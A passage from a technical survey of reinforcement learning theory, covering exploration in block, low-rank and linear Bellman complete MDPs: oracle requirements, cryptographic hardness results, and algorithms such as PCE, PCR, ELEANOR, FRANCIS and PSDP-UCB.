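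Mhammedi and colleagues rely on BRIEE, which used gradient methods with small networks, for evidence that the minimax objective is practical, but they do not prove that it is easy to solve. They also leave open whether an efficient algorithm can have low regret in this setting, or match the much smaller sample bounds of algorithms such as OLIVE.

### PCE and the backup cover

Rohatgi and Foster returned to block MDPs to see whether a simpler oracle would be enough. Their algorithm, PCE, is a modified HOMER that needs only two-context regression, the task of predicting a label from a pair of pictures. They had to change both the algorithm and the proof to remove HOMER's reachability assumption.

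PCE, like HOMER, learns the rewards it uses to build the cover. It picks a sample picture from step h + 1 and gives a high reward to pictures that its classifier treats nearly the same as the sample. Ideally, a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the chance of reaching the hidden state that produced the sample. But the classifier has hardly any data from missed states, so pictures from those states may wrongly get a high reward as well.

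Truncation alone cannot correct this. Suppose the best policy reaches the target room with probability 0.3, and another policy passes through 50 missed rooms with probability 0.008 each. If the classifier gives each of these rooms a reward of 1, the second policy earns 0.4 without ever reaching the target. The inequality for non-negative rewards still guarantees that PSDP returns a policy with a high reward, but this reward no longer measures how often the agent reaches the target.

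However, a policy can be misled in this way only if it visits missed states fairly often, so it can supply the data that the classifier lacks. PCE takes advantage of this with an outer loop:

1. It builds covers for all the steps, as HOMER does.
2. It adds the resulting policies to a backup cover.
3. It starts again from the first step, now collecting half of its data with policies from the backup cover.

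Rohatgi and Foster prove that, with high probability, each round either produces valid covers or finds a policy that visits a hidden state the backup cover had practically never reached. The second outcome can occur at most SH times, because there are only SH combinations of hidden state and time step. PCE always runs SH rounds and returns the policies from all of them, because it cannot detect which round succeeded. For every hidden state, the final set contains a policy that reaches it with a probability within ε of the maximum.

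For the robot, this means 2,000 rounds and up to four million policies. Under PCE's settings at ε = 0.1, a state counts as discovered once a random policy from the backup cover reaches it with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. At that probability, the agent needs more than 10¹⁸ episodes to expect to see the state once. The total number of episodes is still polynomial when the regression oracle needs only polynomially many samples.

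## Which learning problems exploration requires, 2024 to 2026

OLIVE's optimistic search is NP-hard even in tabular problems, but that result covers only one algorithm. HOMER, MusIK and PCE explore block MDPs without an optimistic search, so at least part of the difficulty comes from optimism. Exploration may still be harder than ordinary prediction, because each of these algorithms relies on an oracle for some learning problem. Since 2024, researchers have compared these oracles directly to find out which learning problems an agent must be able to solve to explore, and which are sufficient.

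### Predicting from one picture or from two

Rohatgi and Foster state their results in terms of two prediction problems. Both start from a class Φ of candidate decoders that contains the true one, φ⋆. In one-context regression, the learner receives independent samples of an observation x and a label y, which is 0 or 1, with

average of y given x = f(φ⋆(x)),

where f is an unknown function of the hidden state. The learner must predict f(φ⋆(x)) with a small mean squared error. For example, the robot with the camera might take a picture, follow a fixed policy to the end of the episode, and record whether it received a reward. The chance of a reward depends on the picture only through the room and the direction the robot faces.

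In two-context regression, the label depends on a pair of observations:

average of y given x₁ and x₂ = f(φ⋆(x₁), φ⋆(x₂)).

For example, x₂ might be the picture the robot saw after seeing x₁ and turning left, or a picture from a different episode, and y records which. HOMER and PCE learn from pairs like these. The definition also requires that the two pictures be related only through their hidden states. If the robot knows which room the first picture shows, the lighting in that picture doesn't help it predict the second.

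Neither problem requires much data. With n samples, the best possible error in one-context regression is at most about (S + log(|Φ|/δ))/n, where S is the number of hidden states and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For the robot, with 100 hidden states and 2¹⁰⁰ decoders, about 17,000 samples would give an error of 0.01, ignoring constants. The difficulty is computing time, because the obvious method tries every decoder.

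Both definitions require less of the oracle than most earlier papers did. The oracle only has to succeed on data that fit the equation above, whereas many earlier oracles had to find the best fit to arbitrary data. It may also return any accurate predictor, while MusIK and BRIEE need one built from a decoder in Φ. Finding such a decoder is NP-hard for many classes, but theorists think the problem is unlikely to be NP-hard when the oracle can return any accurate predictor.

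### Exploration requires regression

An efficient reinforcement learning algorithm for block MDPs can also solve one-context regression, because the regression data can be turned into a one-step game. The agent sees x, guesses a number a between 0 and 1, and receives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − (a − y)², where y is the label. If y is 1 for 70 percent of the pictures from some hidden state, a guess of 0.5 earns 0.75 on average, a guess of 1 earns 0.70, and a guess of 0.7 earns 0.79. The best policy always guesses f(φ⋆(x)), so learning to play well solves the regression problem.

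Reinforcement learning is therefore intractable wherever regression is. Since regression often works in practice, Golowich and colleagues asked whether exploration is still hard when regression is easier.

One-context regression is enough for exploration in several special cases. If the episode has one step, random actions produce all the data the agent needs. If the agent knows a policy that produces varied data, fitted Q-iteration solves the problem with H regressions, one for each step of the episode. One-context regression is also enough when the best action in each state is better than the others by a fixed gap, or when the hidden states change deterministically.

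In the combination lock, an example of the deterministic case, an agent can use its own actions as labels. It takes a random action at the first step and labels the next picture with that action. The correct action leads along the chain and the other leads to a dead end, so a regression that predicts the action from the picture learns to tell the two states apart. The reward works poorly as a label because the agent almost never sees any.

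### An environment where actions make poor labels

Golowich and colleagues designed an environment in which this method fails. The hidden state at each step is a random bit and a count of the agent's correct guesses so far. The agent acts by guessing the bit. The count goes up if the guess is right, and the environment then draws a new bit.

Any fixed sequence of actions produces the same distribution over hidden states. A long sequence of blind guesses almost always contains a mistake. The pictures have the same distribution after a guess of 0 as after a guess of 1, so a regression on the action learns nothing. An agent that could read the bit from the picture would guess correctly every time. But to learn to read the bit, the agent needs labels related to it, which it can produce only with a policy that already responds to the bit.

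### Learning parities with noise

Golowich and colleagues used a problem from cryptography called learning parities with noise to prove that exploration takes more computing time than regression. The problem has a secret key k of n bits. Each sample gives a random string u of n bits and the parity ⟨u,k⟩, which is 0 if the number of positions where both u and k have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. For example, the key 1011 and the string 1101 both have a 1 in the first and fourth positions, so the parity is 0.

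Without noise, each sample is a linear equation modulo 2, and a computer can solve 100 such equations almost instantly by adding them together to eliminate unknowns. In the noisy problem, each equation is correct only with probability 1/2 + δ. Adding two equations with advantages of δ₁ and δ₂ over a coin flip gives an equation with an advantage of only 2δ₁δ₂. If each equation is correct 60 percent of the time, a sum of two is correct 52 percent of the time, and a sum of four 50.08 percent of the time. Elimination adds many equations together, so the equations it produces quickly become almost as unreliable as coin flips.

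On the order of n/δ² equations are still enough to identify the key, or about 10,000 for n = 100 and δ = 0.1. But trying every key would take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, and the known faster methods take almost exponential time.

### Why exploration loses more of the signal

A two-step environment contains the main idea of the proof. The hidden state is a random bit b, and the action a, which is 0 or 1, changes it to b + a, again modulo 2. Each picture contains a random string u and the number

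⟨u,k⟩ + b + e,

where e is noise that equals 1 with probability 1/2 − δ. It also contains an encrypted copy of b that anyone who knows k can read. The decoder is therefore easy to compute with the key, and the agent must find the key.

In a regression problem, the agent has a label y. If the label is useful, it either agrees or disagrees with b with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Adding y to the number in the picture cancels b and leaves a noisy parity with an advantage of 2δε.

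In exploration, the agent wants a policy that always reaches state 0, which means choosing a = b. It has no label, only two pictures from the same episode. Adding their numbers and the action cancels b but combines two noise terms, which leaves an advantage of 2δ². With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.25, regression produces equations that are correct 50.5 percent of the time and exploration produces ones that are correct 50.02 percent of the time, so the agent needs about 625 times as many of the weaker equations for the same information. Golowich and colleagues prove that it has no better method by showing how to simulate episodes of this environment from equations with the smaller advantage. An agent that explored as efficiently as regression would therefore solve the harder parity problem about as efficiently as the easier one.

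Random actions reach both states half the time here, so this example shows only that nearly perfect policies cannot be found efficiently. To show the same for ordinary policy covers, Golowich and colleagues use the environment that counts correct guesses. Each picture contains a noisy equation for every guess so far, in shuffled order, so it reveals how many guesses were correct but not which ones.

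The noise terms in one episode are then dependent, which can make the parity problem easy. For example, if exactly one equation in every group of three is wrong, a known attack finds the key in polynomial time. Golowich and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard as long as each noise term is close to a coin flip even when the earlier ones are known.

### The size of the gap

If exploration took only a fixed polynomial factor longer than regression, a method for parities with advantage δ would give one for advantage roughly δ², and repeating the argument would give δ⁴, δ⁸ and so on. Ten repetitions would turn 0.1 into 10⁻¹⁰²⁴, and each would multiply the running time by only a polynomial factor. Golowich and colleagues assume that no such method exists at the extreme noise level δ = 2^(−n/log log n), meaning that no algorithm finds the key in time 2^(cn/log log n) for any constant c.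 The best known algorithm is slower than this.

Under this assumption, for every constant C there is a family of block MDPs in which building a policy cover takes at least

(H · A · S · log|Φ|)^C

times as long as regression. The full theorem has a qualification. It shows that exploration needs either more time or more samples than regression, and it limits the length of the programs it compares.

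Golowich and colleagues point out further restrictions. The regression algorithm works only on pictures that the environment could produce. The result also covers only exploration without a reward, because the horizon in the proof is so short that an agent looking for a reward could try every sequence of actions. Regression in these environments also takes almost exponential time. The theorem leaves open whether exploration ever takes more than the square of the time regression takes, and nobody has found a case where regression takes polynomial time but exploration in a block MDP does not.

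### Why a regression oracle is not enough

A separate theorem in the same paper covers agents that can call a regression oracle, and it also applies when the agent seeks a reward. The environments in this theorem scramble the pictures with a pseudorandom permutation, a cipher whose output no fast algorithm can distinguish from random strings. The agent may choose any labels it can compute and ask the oracle to predict them.

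However, any labels that a fast algorithm can produce are practically unrelated to the hidden state, so the best prediction is nearly constant, and the agent could compute it without the oracle by averaging the labels. The oracle therefore does not help, and without it the agent would have to break the cipher. With N = H·A·S·log|Φ| and some constant c > 0, the agent needs either running time of at least 2^(Nᶜ) or an oracle whose error is at most 2^(−Nᶜ).

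This number is far larger than the gap in running time above, but the two measure different things. The theorem rules out any general method for turning one-context regression into exploration, so an oracle for block MDPs must do more than predict the labels an agent can attach to single pictures. The theorem does not show that exploration is harder than regression, because regression on the scrambled pictures is just as intractable.

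### Two-context regression is necessary and sufficient

The agent can get the missing labels from pairs of pictures, because it always knows whether two pictures came from the same episode. In the guessing environment, if the count goes from 3 to 4 after a guess of 1, the bit in the first picture must have been 1. Pairs from the same episode therefore differ from mismatched pairs in a way that reveals the bit. PCE shows that two-context regression is enough to explore any block MDP.

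Rohatgi and Foster also proved the converse, by turning two-context regression into a two-step game. The agent sees x₁ and guesses y, giving a number a between 0 and 1. It then sees x₂ with probability 1 − (a − y)², and a blank observation otherwise. To explore, the agent must find, for each hidden state s, a policy that reaches s nearly as often as possible. That policy has to guess y well whenever x₂ comes from s.

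Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and y is 1 when pictures x₁ and x₂ show the same room. The policy for reaching A outputs 1 if x₁ shows A and 0 if it shows B, while the policy for reaching B does the opposite. Which policy correctly predicts y for a new pair therefore depends on x₂. Rohatgi and Foster use one-context regression to learn to predict each policy's squared error from x₂ alone, and then use the policy with the smallest predicted error.

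The proof requires a regularity condition because of the blank screen. Two of the hidden states must each have a single observation that every decoder in Φ recognises. The condition is mild, since adding two such states to a class does not make regression much harder.

Two-context regression is thus a minimal oracle for exploring block MDPs, and exploration in this setting can avoid the intractable search behind global optimism. The oracle is known to be necessary only for agents that must reach every hidden state with nearly the highest possible probability. Rohatgi and Foster do not know whether it is necessary for a cover that reaches each state with a fixed fraction of that probability, or for finding a good policy for one given reward. These tasks might be easier in some block MDPs.

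### The benefit of resets

Video games and physics simulators often let the agent save the current state and return to it later. Rohatgi and Foster prove that with such resets, one-context regression is enough to explore a block MDP. Their algorithm, PCR, builds a policy cover step by step as PCE does, but uses one-context regression instead of regression on pairs.

PCR stores a set of pictures x₁, …, x_m from step h. It then repeatedly returns to a random stored picture, takes a random action and records the next picture x′. For a particular stored picture xᵢ and action a, the label of x′ is 1 if the agent started from xᵢ and took a, and 0 otherwise. The best prediction is

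T(x′|xᵢ,a) / Σ T(x′|xⱼ,a′),

where the sum runs over all stored pictures xⱼ and actions a′. In a block MDP, this ratio depends only on the hidden state of x′. Suppose there are two stored pictures and two actions, and the four combinations lead to room A with probabilities 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. For the combination with probability 0.8, the prediction is 0.8/2.0 = 0.4 for every picture of room A, whatever the lighting.

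PCR fits one such predictor for each stored picture and action, so each regression has only x′ as its input. It treats two new pictures as equivalent if all the predictors give nearly the same values for both. Without resets, the robot would have only one continuation of each stored picture and would have to learn from many different starting pictures at once, which is why PCE needs pairs.

PCR shows that resets can save computation, because no general method can turn one-context regression into exploration without them. Rohatgi and Foster describe this as the first proof of such a benefit. *To Distill or Decide?* points out that seeing the hidden states during training also has a provable computational benefit. Resets can also reduce the number of samples needed. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* studies agents whose policy class may not contain an optimal policy. With resets, a measure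 of the class called its spanning capacity determines how many samples these agents need in the worst case. Without resets, a small spanning capacity does not guarantee that they can learn from few samples.

Rohatgi and Foster prove only that agents with resets must be able to solve one-context regression with noiseless labels. Theorists believe that the noisy version is much harder for some classes, including parities, so it is not quite settled that one-context regression is the minimal oracle for these agents.

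### Block MDPs and low-rank MDPs

PCR fails in general low-rank MDPs because the ratio it must predict can depend on x′ in ways that the feature class does not describe. Rohatgi and Foster show that this problem is not specific to PCR. They study environments where the next observation depends on the current one only through its hidden state, but the hidden state no longer determines how the environment produces observations. These environments are still low-rank MDPs, with rank at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions.

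In their example, each observation is a point in n-dimensional space, and the hidden state is which side of a flat surface through the origin the point lies on. One-context regression for this class takes polynomial time. But no polynomial-time algorithm can explore, even with resets, unless a standard cryptographic assumption called continuous learning with errors is false. This assumption concerns recovering a secret vector from noisy linear measurements, and it can be based on the worst-case hardness of finding short vectors in lattices.

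The environment resembles a combination lock. At each step, the next observation comes from one of two distributions, depending on the current hidden state and on whether the agent chose the correct action. A flat surface almost separates the two distributions, so an agent that knew the surface could tell nearly every time whether its action was correct. But no fast algorithm can distinguish either distribution from a third one unrelated to the correct actions, so an agent using a fast algorithm can't tell whether it has made progress.

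The regression oracle is useless here because of the word "almost". If the agent labels each observation with the action that preceded it, the average label is not exactly a function of which side of the surface the observation is on, and the oracle has no guarantee for such data. An oracle that found the best surface for arbitrary labels would help, but finding that surface is itself intractable under the same kind of assumption. RVFS, an earlier algorithm that explores low-rank MDPs with resets, does rely on an oracle that can handle such data.

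The theorem shows that block MDPs are easier to explore than low-rank MDPs, at least with resets and a one-context oracle. It does not identify the right oracle for low-rank MDPs. Rohatgi and Foster suggest regression on ratios of transition probabilities, since PCR and HOMER exploit these ratios in block MDPs. Rohatgi and Foster leave open whether a two-context version would be enough.

### Evaluation, planning and constrained planning

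Huang and colleagues compare oracles for low-rank MDPs in another way. They measure the cost of a task by the number and accuracy of the supervised learning problems it takes to solve it. Each problem has a fixed class of functions and a simple loss, and the oracle returns a function whose average loss is close to the lowest in the class. They rank three tasks:

| Task | What it computes | Calls to the oracle | Error allowed per call |
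|---|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation | The values of a given policy in a given model | 1 | ε²/H |
| Planning | The values of the best policy in a given model | H | ε²/(AC)²ᴴ |
| Constrained planning | The highest such values over all models that fit the data | about 2^(d²) · H | ε²/(AC)²ᴴ |

ε is the allowed error in the values, and C ≥ 1 measures how well the data cover the states that follow them. The entries omit logarithmic factors. Constrained planning is a form of global optimism.

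Policy evaluation takes little computation because the policy is fixed. The agent can simulate the policy to the end of the episode and predict the total reward by ordinary linear regression in the model's features. Opt-AC's version, which caps the values, can take up to H − 1 regressions. Planning requires taking a maximum over actions at every step, and errors can grow each time. With H = 20, four actions, ε = 0.1 and the best possible coverage, C = 1, each regression would need an error below 10⁻²⁶.

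These figures are for the best methods Huang and colleagues know of, and they say that faster ones may exist. For planning, the tiny error seems to come from the method rather than the task. As with REP-UCB, the agent can plan in polynomial time by running LSVI-UCB on transitions simulated from the learned model. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that REP-UCB and RAFFLE, which plan in such models, are impractical.

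### What "efficient" means for VoX

Huang and colleagues place MOFFLE and SpanRL, the first version of VoX, in the category that requires the most computation. With d = 10, the factor 2^(d²) is about 10³⁰. Mhammedi and colleagues nevertheless describe VoX as efficient. The two descriptions are compatible because the two groups count different things as a single step.

VoX makes a polynomial number of calls to an oracle for its min-max problem, but its guarantee excludes the oracle's running time. Huang and colleagues count only supervised learning problems as single steps, which rules out min-max problems because they nest one optimisation inside another. The best general method they give for the computationally demanding category tries a list of candidates whose length is exponential in d².

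That figure is an upper bound for one method, and MOFFLE's enumeration version avoids it when the feature class is small enough to list. For large classes, a fast solution isn't guaranteed, so the efficiency claim in VoX's theorem excludes a step that may be very slow.

Opt-AC's claim to need only supervised learning also depends on how the oracle is defined. Its oracle must find a nearly optimal function in the class for any data, while Rohatgi and Foster's only has to work when the class describes the data exactly. In the example with the flat surface, the weaker task takes polynomial time but the stronger one is intractable. Opt-AC must also fit a model of the next observation by maximum likelihood, and its theorem doesn't show that this is as easy as one-context regression.

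When the agent has a function class for φ but not for μ, every known oracle-efficient algorithm for general low-rank MDPs without resets uses a min-max oracle. Nobody has proved that this oracle is necessary, and Rohatgi and Foster leave open whether one that only minimises would be enough.

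## Known linear features without linear transitions, 2020 to 2026

When the features are known, an agent does not need an oracle to learn them, and LSVI-UCB can explore a linear MDP efficiently with ordinary linear regression. But LSVI-UCB also depends on the transitions being linear. If only the value functions are linear, its bonuses stop working, and global optimism again requires a search that nobody knows how to do efficiently. Since 2020, researchers have found efficient algorithms for several special cases.

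### Linear Bellman completeness

An environment is linear Bellman complete if its average rewards are linear in the known features φ and, for every weight vector θ, there is a vector θ′ such that

⟨φ(x,a), θ′⟩ = Σ T(x′|x,a) · max ⟨φ(x′,a′), θ⟩

for every state x and action a. In a linear MDP the backup of *every* function is linear, while here only the backups of linear functions have to be. The condition covers all linear MDPs and also the linear-quadratic regulator.

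Mhammedi and colleagues describe completeness as necessary for least-squares value iteration, which is LSVI-UCB without the bonus. The estimates can diverge without it. If completeness holds and the data are sufficiently varied, the method finds a good policy, so the remaining difficulty is collecting such data.

### How a bonus leaves the linear class

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, give a two-step example with a single feature:

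| First action | Its feature | Next state | Features of the two actions there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | A | 1 and −1 |
| Right | 1 | B or C, with probability 1/2 each | B: 2 and 0; C: −2 and 0 |

For a weight θ, the best value in A is max(θ, −θ) = |θ|. The average best value after going right is

½ max(2θ, 0) + ½ max(−2θ, 0) = |θ|.

Both first actions have feature 1 and the same backup, so the backup is linear in the feature, with weight |θ|. The environment is not a linear MDP, because these two actions lead to different states despite having the same feature.

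With one feature, the elliptical bonus is s·|φ|, where s shrinks as data accumulate. The largest bonus is s in A and 2s in B and C. Backing up the bonus therefore gives s for going left and 2s for going right, but a linear function must give both actions the same value. If the agent has tried them equally often, regression gives 1.5s, which is too low for going right.

Capping the estimates causes a similar problem. Suppose one action has feature 1 and leads to a state whose actions have features 1 and −1, while another has feature 2 and leads to a state whose actions have features 2 and −2. The backups are |θ| and 2|θ|, which are linear in the feature. With θ = 1 and a cap of 1, both backups become 1, but a linear function would make the second twice the first.

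An algorithm cannot just leave out the cap. The bonus at each step must exceed the regression error at that step, which grows with the bonuses from all later steps because the regression targets include them. If each bonus had to be ten times the sum of the later ones, the first bonus in a 20-step episode would be about 5.6 × 10¹⁹ times the last.

The analysis of policy covers can also fail here, because the truncation argument sends hard-to-reach states to a terminal state. This lowers the values of some actions but not others, so the imaginary environment may no longer be linear Bellman complete.

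### ELEANOR

Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, keep every value function linear by applying optimism to the weights instead of to individual states. Before each episode, their algorithm, ELEANOR, chooses weights θ₁, …, θ_H for all time steps together:

maximise max ⟨φ(x₁,a), θ₁⟩

subject to, for every step h,

θₕ = Λₕ⁻¹ Σ φ · (r + max ⟨φ(x′,a′), θₕ₊₁⟩) + ξₕ and ξₕᵀΛₕξₕ ≤ α.

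The first term in θₕ is the ridge regression estimate that LSVI-UCB would compute from the next step's weights. The vector ξₕ moves the weights within an ellipsoid around this estimate. A further constraint replaces the cap and keeps the predicted values within a fixed range at all states and actions. The function stays linear because this constraint restricts the weights.

ELEANOR is optimistic only about the start of the episode. It cannot be optimistic everywhere because changing the weights to raise one action's value can lower another's. With a single feature, for example, a larger weight raises the value of an action with feature 1 and lowers that of an action with feature −1.

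With rewards of up to 1 per step, ELEANOR's regret bound over K episodes is of order dH²√K, a factor of √d smaller than the original bound for LSVI-UCB. Its value functions have no bonus, so the proof has to account for only d unknown weights, and not also for the d² entries of a covariance matrix.

ELEANOR's search is hard, like GOLF's, because the maximum over actions makes the constraints non-convex, even though every value function is linear. For one-step problems, ELEANOR reduces to a form of LinUCB and is easy to compute. Zanette and colleagues leave open whether it can be implemented efficiently for longer episodes, but say the difficulty "should not be seen as a fundamental barrier".

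### FRANCIS

The same year, Zanette, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Reward-Agnostic Navigation with Linear Value Iteration*, presented an efficient algorithm that explores without a bonus. FRANCIS ignores the real reward and works forwards through the episode. To explore step h, it repeats the following:

1. It draws a random vector ξ from a normal distribution with covariance σΛₕ⁻¹, so ξ tends to be long in directions with little data.
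2. It sets the reward to ⟨φ(x,a), ξ⟩ at step h and to zero at earlier steps, and plans a policy by least-squares value iteration on the data from those steps.
3. The agent runs the policy and adds the new transition at step h to its data.

The artificial reward is linear, so completeness applies and planning requires only linear regressions. At the end, the agent can use the collected data to find a good policy for any linear reward.

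The guarantee depends on the explorability coefficient

ν = min over θ of max over π of |⟨average of φ under π, θ⟩|,

where θ has length 1 and ν takes its value at the worst time step. If no policy's average features have a component in some direction, ν is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

When the total reward is at most 1, FRANCIS needs on the order of d³H³/ε² episodes, but this bound holds only for errors ε below about ν/√d. With d = 10, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 8 × 10⁸ episodes. If ν = 0.001, however, ε has to be about 0.0003, which raises the bound to 8 × 10¹³. As with HOMER, a direction that hardly affects the reward can therefore determine the number of episodes needed.

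### Bonuses with linear backups

Golowich and Moitra removed the explorability assumption by designing a bonus whose backup is linear. Completeness guarantees a linear backup for the function max ⟨φ(x,a), w⟩, with the maximum over actions, for any fixed vector w. It therefore also guarantees one for an average of such functions over many vectors w. This suggests the bonus

F(x) = β · average of max ⟨φ(x,a), w⟩,

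where w is normally distributed with covariance Λ⁻¹.

In the three-state example, this bonus is about 0.8s in each of A, B and C, so going left and going right have the same backup, as linearity requires. The bonus depends on how much the available actions differ, and F is zero in any state where all the actions have the same features. Golowich and Moitra prove that this is enough for optimism, because the agent has no meaningful choice in such a state.

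They still need a way to limit the bonus without an ordinary cap. Their solution combines three maxima over actions:

max ⟨φ, u⟩ + max ⟨φ, v⟩ − max ⟨φ, u + v⟩,

where u points in a little-explored direction and v in a well-explored one. Each term has a linear backup, so the whole expression does too. Suppose one of two actions has features of zero, and the other has ⟨φ,u⟩ = 100 and ⟨φ,v⟩ = −1. The three maxima are 100, 0 and 99, which gives a bonus of 1. Doubling u changes them to 200, 0 and 199, and the bonus is still 1.

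Which vectors u and v work depends on the state, but the bonus must use the same ones in every state to keep its backup linear. The algorithm therefore averages over random choices of u and v. The features of A actions span at most A dimensions, and the chance that a random vector comes close to the required direction falls exponentially with A. To compensate, the algorithm must multiply the bonus by a factor exponential in A.

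The resulting algorithm, PSDP-UCB, handles random transitions and needs (HdA/ε)^O(A) episodes and a similar amount of computation. Even if the exponent were only A, with d = 10, H = 20 and ε = 0.1 the bound would be 1.6 × 10⁷ episodes for two actions and 10⁴³ for ten. Golowich and Moitra do not know whether the exponential dependence on the number of actions is necessary.

### Noise outside the data

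*Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, 2024) allows any number of actions but requires deterministic transitions. The starting state and the rewards can still be random, so the agent may never see the same state twice.

The algorithm adds random noise to the estimated weights, as randomised least-squares value iteration does. It estimates the reward and the value of the next state in separate regressions. The state and action determine the target of the second regression, so the target has no random error to average out. The fit is exact for any feature vector in the span of the data, which is the set of all weighted sums of the feature vectors recorded at that step.

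The algorithm adds noise to the value weights only in directions orthogonal to this span. If all the data have features (1, 0), it perturbs only the second weight, so predictions for (1, 0) don't change. The noise can grow exponentially over the episode, but it has an effect only when the agent encounters features outside the span. Each such episode adds a dimension to the span at some step, which can happen at most dH times. For d = 10 and H = 20, the noise has an effect in at most 200 episodes, however large it is.

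Wu and colleagues obtain a bound of order d⁴H³/ε² episodes. They also drop the assumption, used in the analyses of ELEANOR, FRANCIS and PSDP-UCB, that the weights of the value functions have bounded length. Even in a tabular problem, if 100 states all lead to one rewarding state, a single backup turns a weight vector of length 1 into one of length 10.

The algorithm instead limits the predicted values at all states and actions. To enforce this limit, it needs an oracle that finds the state and action with the highest ⟨φ(x,a), θ⟩ in the whole environment. For the robot with the camera, this would mean searching through every possible picture. LSVI-UCB only compares the actions available in one state at a time.

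### Finding every reachable direction

In 2026, Mhammedi and colleagues removed this oracle for deterministic transitions. Their algorithm only has to find the best action in a given state, which is easy when there are few enough actions to list. It works forwards through the episode and finds, for each step h, the subspace S that contains the features the agent can reach:

1. S starts empty. For each of a set of perpendicular directions θ outside S, the algorithm plans one policy to maximise ⟨φ(x,a), θ⟩ at step h and another to minimise it.
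2. The agent runs both policies and counts how often its features at step h lie outside S.
3. If this happens often enough, the algorithm keeps the policy, adds a new direction to S and returns to step 1.
4. If it happens too rarely for every θ, the algorithm moves on to the next time step.

S can grow at most d times. The algorithm plans by fitted Q-iteration, using data from the policies it kept for earlier steps. Since transitions are deterministic and the artificial rewards are known, the regression targets contain no noise. If the data span all the features the agent can reach from a given starting state, each regression is exact on those features. The planned policy is then optimal from that starting state, not just good on average.

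This makes the test in step 2 reliable. If the policies that maximize and minimize ⟨φ,θ⟩ from a given starting state keep the agent inside S for every direction θ, then so does every other policy from that state. A small fraction of starting states may be exceptions, but the others contribute no error that could grow at later steps. With random transitions, the regressions would be only approximately correct, so errors could again grow from step to step, and the truncation argument is not available here.

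The algorithm must also choose new directions that its future data will span. Among n + 1 vectors drawn independently from the same distribution in d dimensions, at most d can lie outside the span of all the others, because any such vectors are linearly independent. The chance that the last vector lies outside the span of the first n is therefore at most d/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. For d = 10 and n = 999, this bound is 1 percent.

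Finally, the algorithm uses an approximate barycentric spanner to collect data on the real rewards. It estimates the reward weights at each step by ridge regression and plans as if the estimates were exact. Only the reward weights need bounded length.

The guaranteed number of episodes is polynomial but large. With the published settings, a single test in step 2 takes on the order of d⁶H⁶/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 10, H = 20 and an error of 1 out of a possible total reward of 20, this is about 6 × 10¹³ episodes, while Wu and colleagues' bound for their whole algorithm is about 8 × 10⁷. At least in the current proofs, removing the oracle greatly increases the amount of data required.

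### When every policy has linear values

*Linear Q^π realizability* is another way, besides completeness, to relax linear transitions. It assumes that the Q-function of every policy is linear in the known features. Zanette and colleagues showed in the ELEANOR paper that neither condition implies the other. Adding features can break completeness but not Q^π realizability.

*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for this setting, again with deterministic transitions, random rewards and random starting states. In each state, the agent tries an action whose elliptical uncertainty is still high, if there is one. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

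After the episode, the agent finds the last step at which it tried an uncertain action. It records that state and action with the total reward that followed, and discards the rest. Such records normally become outdated when the agent changes its policy, because the old policy produced the reward. A simulator could replay the episode from the same state, but without one, the agent may never return to that state.

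The algorithm avoids this by *freezing* its choice in a state once all the actions there are well explored. It then estimates the values in that state only from the data it had when it froze the choice. In that data, the agent passed only through frozen states after the recorded action. Since transitions are deterministic, taking the same action again would lead to the same states and choices, so the recorded reward remains a valid sample under every later policy.

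The regret is of order dH³√K after K episodes. The proof fails for random transitions because the same action could later lead to unexplored states, where the agent's choices still change. Ke and colleagues also tested a simpler version on two standard balancing tasks, CartPole and InvertedPendulum, where it performed better with freezing than without.

### When only the optimal values are linear

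The weaker assumption that only the optimal values are linear is not enough for efficient computation. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) consider environments with deterministic transitions, a constant number of actions, and optimal functions V⋆ and Q⋆ that are both linear in known features. An agent can learn in these environments from polynomially many samples, but no randomised algorithm can do so in polynomial time unless NP = RP. This would mean that randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most theorists consider very unlikely. The proof turns a logical formula with at most one solution into an environment of this kind.

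A year later, *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) proved a running-time lower bound exponential in the number of features and the horizon. The bound assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than NP ≠ RP.

Random rewards seem essential to this hardness. According to Wu and colleagues, an earlier algorithm by Wen and Van Roy is efficient when Q⋆ is linear and both transitions and rewards are deterministic. By contrast, under linear Bellman completeness with deterministic transitions, the algorithm of Mhammedi and colleagues runs in polynomial time even with random rewards, for any finite number of actions. The hardness results therefore do not settle whether linear Bellman complete environments are hard when transitions are random.

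PSDP-UCB is efficient in those environments if the number of actions is a small constant, and FRANCIS is efficient if every feature direction is reachable. As of July 2026, it was still an open problem whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for random transitions and many actions without the reachability assumption.
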